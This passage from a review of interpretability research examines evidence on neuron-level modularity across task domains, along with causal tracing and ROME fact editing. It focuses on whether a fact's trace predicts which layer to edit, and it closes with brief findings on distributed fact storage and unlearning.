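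Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, made such a comparison in a much smaller model, Pythia-410M. They trained it from scratch and applied attribution patching at every step of early training, using 14 tasks modelled on those of Han and colleagues. Two of the tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these", one with regular plurals and the other with irregular ones. Before training, when the weights were random, these two tasks already shared 15% of their top neurons, compared with the 1% expected for random lists. Some overlap can therefore come from the prompts and the architecture alone.

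Training then increased the overlap in two sudden jumps, at about steps 18 and 80, to between 53% and 61%. A second training run had similar jumps. The physical reasoning tasks, which the model was not learning, overlapped about as much with tasks from other domains as with each other. This fits the view of Han and colleagues that the division appears as a model gains ability.

Han and colleagues suggest that models separate different kinds of computation to keep them from interfering with each other, both during learning and when a problem needs several at once. Li and Li argue that avoiding interference can't be the origin of this separation, since the partition exists before learning. This conclusion is too strong, because the early overlap they found is between two nearly identical grammar tasks, and the untrained model had no comparable grouping of the physical tasks. Their evidence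 also comes from only two runs of one small model.

### What the attribution score leaves out

Attribution patching compares two prompts, so it gives a score of zero to any neuron that is equally active in both. For example, one arithmetic pair is "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Neurons that respond to subtraction, or to the need for a numerical answer, may be equally active in both prompts. All four domains could depend on such neurons, and this would not increase the measured overlap.

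Han and colleagues also scored only MLP neurons, leaving out attention. The choice of unit can reverse the result. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, searching for each task's circuit, meaning the components the task depends on. When the components were whole attention heads and MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit did. When the components were individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

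The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but varied from example to example. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of only 3.9% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 88.6% for heads and layers. A list of neurons chosen by adding up scores over many examples may therefore describe few of those examples well. A second attribution method also selected largely different neurons for the same task. Li and Subramani found almost no overlap between the neurons for addition and those for Boolean logic, both of which Han and colleagues would count as formal reasoning. This is a reason for caution about how broad the domains are, but it doesn't directly contradict Han and colleagues, because the models and selection rules differ.

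Even a shared component may not do the same thing in every task. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that an attention head may respond to different facts, and affect later components differently, depending on the task.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested many of their tasks in brain scans, so assigning them to brain networks is partly a hypothesis. This further weakens the claim that models mirror the brain, but it doesn't affect the overlap between tasks. Their method also doesn't measure the connections between neurons, so it can't show whether the specialized neurons form clusters in the graph of weights.

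In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to group neurons and texts instead of choosing the domains in advance. They recorded how active each neuron was on thousands of texts in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The algorithm then sorted the neurons and texts together into a chosen number of modules. It moved one neuron or text at a time to raise the average activation inside modules while keeping their sizes balanced. The resulting modules included recognizable groups for programming, mathematics and writing. With 20 modules instead of 10, the writing group split into creative, formal and professional writing.

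The separation between these modules is partly built in, because the algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one of them. Yu and colleagues used the average activity of 15 modules in the 7-billion-parameter model to predict which of seven categories a text belonged to. Their predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 79% when the neurons were grouped by k-means. Many ways of grouping neurons evidently preserve information about the topic. Yu and colleagues didn't ablate the modules, so their results show which neurons are active together but not whether any task needs the modules.

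### Separate functions in shared neurons

Two tasks can use all the same neurons and still be separable. In the invented network from the first section, output *A* is *p* + *q* and output *B* is *p* − *q*, so deleting either neuron damages both tasks. But setting both neurons to their average removes only the difference between them, so *A* is still correct while *B* is always zero. Removing only the sum makes *A* always zero and leaves *B* correct. The two tasks depend on different directions in the space of activations, and a test that deletes whole neurons can't separate them.

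Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this in recurrent networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks, such as responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus or reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. They scored how well ablations could damage each of two tasks while sparing the other. In networks with tanh, a smooth activation function, ablating the neurons most associated with each task scored 0.00, and searching for better neurons to ablate raised the score only to 0.08. Ablating directions scored 0.37 when the directions had to be at right angles, and 0.47 without that restriction.

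Low overlap between the neurons used for different tasks can therefore be evidence for functional modularity, but high overlap doesn't rule it out. The evidence is weaker for language models. Saha and colleagues found one set of directions in which sentences with the same grammar lie close together and another in which paraphrases do. They did not remove either set to test whether the model would lose its ability to process grammar but still process meaning.

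## Are facts stored in particular layers?

A single fact is much narrower than a task or a domain such as formal reasoning. If a language model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", its weights must supply that answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced such facts to MLP layers in the middle of the model and rewrote them there. However, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layer where a fact's trace is strongest hardly predicts where an edit will work.

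### Tracing a fact through the model

Causal tracing is a form of patching that measures how much each state (the vector at one token after one layer) contributes to a correct answer. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save every state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject and usually gets the answer wrong.
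3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved state, then let the model continue as normal.

The total effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. A state's indirect effect is the probability in the restored run minus the probability in the corrupted run. For a similar prompt, Hase and colleagues give probabilities of 92.3% in the clean run and 0.1% in the corrupted run. If restoring one state brought the probability back to 50%, its indirect effect would be 49.9 percentage points, a little over half of the total effect.

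Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the average total effect of 18.6 points. For the Space Needle, that token is "le", because the model splits "Needle" in two. States at the end of the prompt also had strong effects in the last layers, as expected, since the model computes its answer from them.

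At the last subject token, the effect of MLP outputs peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Tracing MLP layers involves restoring several neighboring layers at once, and Hase and colleagues note that Meng and colleagues restored ten. The method therefore identifies a range of layers more than a single layer.

Meng and colleagues tested whether a restored state only carries a fact from an earlier layer. They restored states at the last subject token while holding that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, so they must depend on later MLP layers to produce the answer, while states in higher layers kept most of their effect. Holding attention outputs at their corrupted values didn't produce this pattern. This is good evidence that recall depends on the middle MLP layers, although it doesn't show that any one of them stores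 the fact.

Meng and colleagues propose that these layers recognize the subject and add its properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They also conjecture that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

Meng and colleagues tested their account with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. The key *k* is the list of activations of the layer's hidden neurons, and the value *Wk* is what the layer adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME changes the value for the Space Needle's key while disturbing the other values as little as possible:

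1. Find the key, *k*\*. Run the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by "Space Needle", and average the hidden neurons' activations at the last subject token.
2. Find the new value, *v*\*. Search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower doesn't become a different kind of thing.
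3. Replace the weight matrix *W* with a new one, *Ŵ*:

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

Here *C* = *KKᵀ*, where the columns of *K* are the keys for other text. Meng and colleagues estimate *C* from a sample of Wikipedia. *C* measures how active the hidden neurons usually are, separately and together. Λ is the gap between the new value and the current one, divided by a number that makes *Ŵk*\* exactly equal to *v*\*. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, and multiplying Λ by that row gives a matrix of rank one, meaning that all of its rows are multiples of a single row.

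The term *C*⁻¹ shifts the change away from neurons that other text activates heavily. Suppose a layer has two hidden neurons, *C* is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, and *k*\* activates both neurons at 1. A key that activates only the first neuron, which other text activates more, at 1 then receives 10% of the change in value. A key that activates only the second at 1 receives 90%. Without *C*⁻¹, each would receive 50%.

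Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. GPT-2 XL gave the target answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% afterwards, but ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%. A version of fine-tuning that limits how far each weight can move scored 92.3% on the edited prompts but only 47.2% on paraphrases, so changing the response to one prompt is a weak test.

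"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduced a harder dataset, CounterFact, made of false statements that a model would not have seen in training. It tests whether the new answer also appears when the prompt is reworded (generalization) and whether similar subjects keep their old answers (specificity). For example, an edit that moves Paris to another country should leave Marseille in France. ROME achieved both, whereas each of the other methods sacrificed one for the other.

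This shows that a middle MLP layer *can* hold a fact in a form that the rest of the model uses. But as with neuron *r* in the invented network, the edit's success doesn't show that the layer held the original fact.

### Whether tracing predicts where edits work

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing using averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact facts for which GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already gave the right answer. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, can rewrite GPT-J's facts by editing layers 4 to 9. But many facts had their strongest traces in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, edits in layers 4 to 9 should work less well on those facts.

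The researchers edited each fact at nine layers, one layer at a time. They gave each edit a rewrite score, which is the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. Raising the probability from 2% to 51% scores 0.5, because 51% is halfway from 2% to 100%. They then compared the rewrite score with the fact's tracing effect at the same layer.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, meaning that facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

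Locating a fact by tracing might help with other kinds of edit, such as erasing the fact, even if it doesn't help with writing a new one. To test this, Hase and colleagues made four variants of the editing problem and tried each with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, one on a single layer and one on five neighboring layers.

| Editing problem | Goal for "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" | Variance explained by layer alone | Most that tracing added |
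|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original problem) | Answer "Sweden" | 68–95% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer that the model gives when noise hides the subject | 7–75% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 64–93% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 38–91% | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject | 35–70% | 3.2 points |

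The ranges cover the four editing methods. Tracing helped most with Fact Forcing, and only when the researchers used fine-tuning. Fact Forcing is the only editing problem in which the model reads a noisy subject, as it does in tracing. Hase and colleagues attribute the link between tracing and editing to this noise, since the other problems vary the target answer and the direction of the change without producing the same result. The link therefore partly returns when both tracing and editing aim to recover a correct answer from a damaged input. Few developers would need such an edit, and even here the choice of layer mattered much more than the tracing results.

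### What the mismatch rules out

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so nearly all edits succeeded and there was little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% must reflect the difference between the last layer and the rest. On their own, the headline figures provide little evidence about whether tracing could help when edits are harder.

Other results in the same paper largely resolve this objection. ROME's success on paraphrases varied far more, and the choice of layer explained only 28% of that variation. Adding tracing raised this to 30%. For ROME's effect on similar subjects, the choice of layer explained 1.1% of the variation, and adding tracing raised this to 1.5%. With fine-tuning of a single layer, rewrite scores depended less on the layer, which explained 75.6% of their variation, and tracing added 0.2 points. Across all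 five problems, four editing methods and three measures of success, tracing never added more than 3.2 points.

Even these small gains don't necessarily favor editing where the trace is strong, because the statistical model allows tracing to have a positive effect at some layers and a negative one at others. When Hase and colleagues averaged the three measures, ROME's success was somewhat negatively related to tracing at most layers. They also checked 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing did not predict success any better for these facts, which suggests the problem isn't that every layer holds a little of each fact.

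This is strong evidence against using a fact's trace to choose which layer to edit, at least with these methods and models, but tracing may still find where the model processes a fact. Hase and colleagues call it a reasonable localization method and credit it with revealing the role of MLP layers at the last subject token. ROME does work better on average when it edits the output at that token than at others.

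The results also fit the conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact, which implies that edits should work in many layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they would find this surprising, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2021) as showing that transformer layers can change places with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite the same paper as showing that swapping layers does great damage.

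If edits work in most layers, a successful edit in one layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there. Wang and Veitch (2024) make this point more generally in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They adapted methods for aligning language models to find the best possible edit at a given location. In a case where successful edits had seemed to support localization, the best edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the whole model. An editing experiment therefore needs a baseline of equally well-optimized edits at other locations, just as an ablation needs a control with random neurons.

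### Tests from 2026

Tracing may add so little partly because choosing a separate layer for each fact improves the results so little. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a variant of ROME on three models and five datasets. They tried every layer to find the best one for each fact, then compared the results with those from the single layer that worked best across a whole dataset. In GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, the new answer was correct 100% of the time with separate layers and 98.7% with one fixed layer. In Gemma3-12B, a newer model, both methods scored 100%.

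The fixed layer did less well on WikiBio, a dataset where edits are harder. It scored 82.6% in GPT-2 XL and 85.4% in Gemma3-12B, compared with 89.0% and 93.0% for separate layers. But the layer chosen by causal tracing scored only 68.9% and 68.2%. The comparison somewhat favors the fixed layer, because Datta and colleagues chose it using the test facts. They also report that a layer chosen on one set of facts generally works well on others, so a developer could find a good layer by trial edits, without causal tracing.

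Tracing can still match editing when researchers compare averages for each layer. The comparisons described in the first section, which found a close match in LLaDA and a weak one in Dream, both used such averages. For Dream, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also measured recall by removing MLP layers and by a gradient-based method. Both agreed closely with tracing, so the mismatch with editing was not specific to one localization method. The match in LLaDA is consistent with the results from GPT-J, because a layer can be important for the average fact and easy to edit on average even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help researchers choose where to edit it.

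*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more favorable result from editing a version of Gemma3 that handles images as well as text. Editing the layers chosen by tracing scored higher than editing the last three layers on four of five measures. Three of the gains were under half a point, and the fourth was from 70.9 to 75.0 on one measure of generalization. The last three layers are also a weak baseline, given how badly ROME did in GPT-J's last layer. A better baseline would be the best fixed layer elsewhere in the model.

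The layer a fact is traced to can also change with the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring localization and editing, reports that "The Space Needle is located in downtown" traced to layer 18, while "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" traced to layer 14. Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower traced to layers 12, 16 and 20. These are only a few examples, but rewording a prompt doesn't change the weights, so they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the strongest trace marks the one layer where a fact is stored.

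Despite these problems, researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, uses it to select a block of six neighboring layers in each model. With a wide block, the exact position of the peak matters less. In Qwen3, training the model to follow instructions moved the peak from layer 8 to layer 14.

### Facts spread over layers and neurons

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers a model needs to recall a fact. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which the vectors for "Angela Merkel" needed no more processing for the model to answer "German". They then skipped as many earlier layers as possible. In the skipped layers, they used vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates, so that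 any information from those layers would favor "English". If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.

They did this for 2,000 CounterFact prompts in each of two models with about 8 billion parameters. Recall needed about five layers on average in Llama 3.1 and seven in Qwen3, and 33% of these sets of layers in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. For about 80% of facts in each model, the search also found a second set of layers that could produce the answer, usually ending much deeper in the model.

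Hochman and colleagues use this to explain the mismatch between tracing and editing. If recall takes several steps, changing any necessary step can make an edit succeed, wherever the rest of the information is. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by editing the models. They also caution that a model may not use the second set of layers in normal operation.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied facts at the level of neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

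Some of these neurons contribute to several facts. One in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the residual stream both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Removing it to erase one fact could weaken the other. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. This may help explain why edits work in so many layers, since later parts of the model could process the same addition similarly wherever it enters.

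The best evidence for more compact storage concerns the subjects of facts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for neurons that respond selectively to particular people, places and other entities. For 200 entities, these neurons were mostly in early layers. For many of the entities, though not all, activating one neuron was enough to make the model give answers consistent with that entity. This doesn't contradict the evidence that facts are spread out, because one neuron can identify the Space Needle while many others supply its city, height and age.

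A model may also keep a fact after it stops giving the answer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods it tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.
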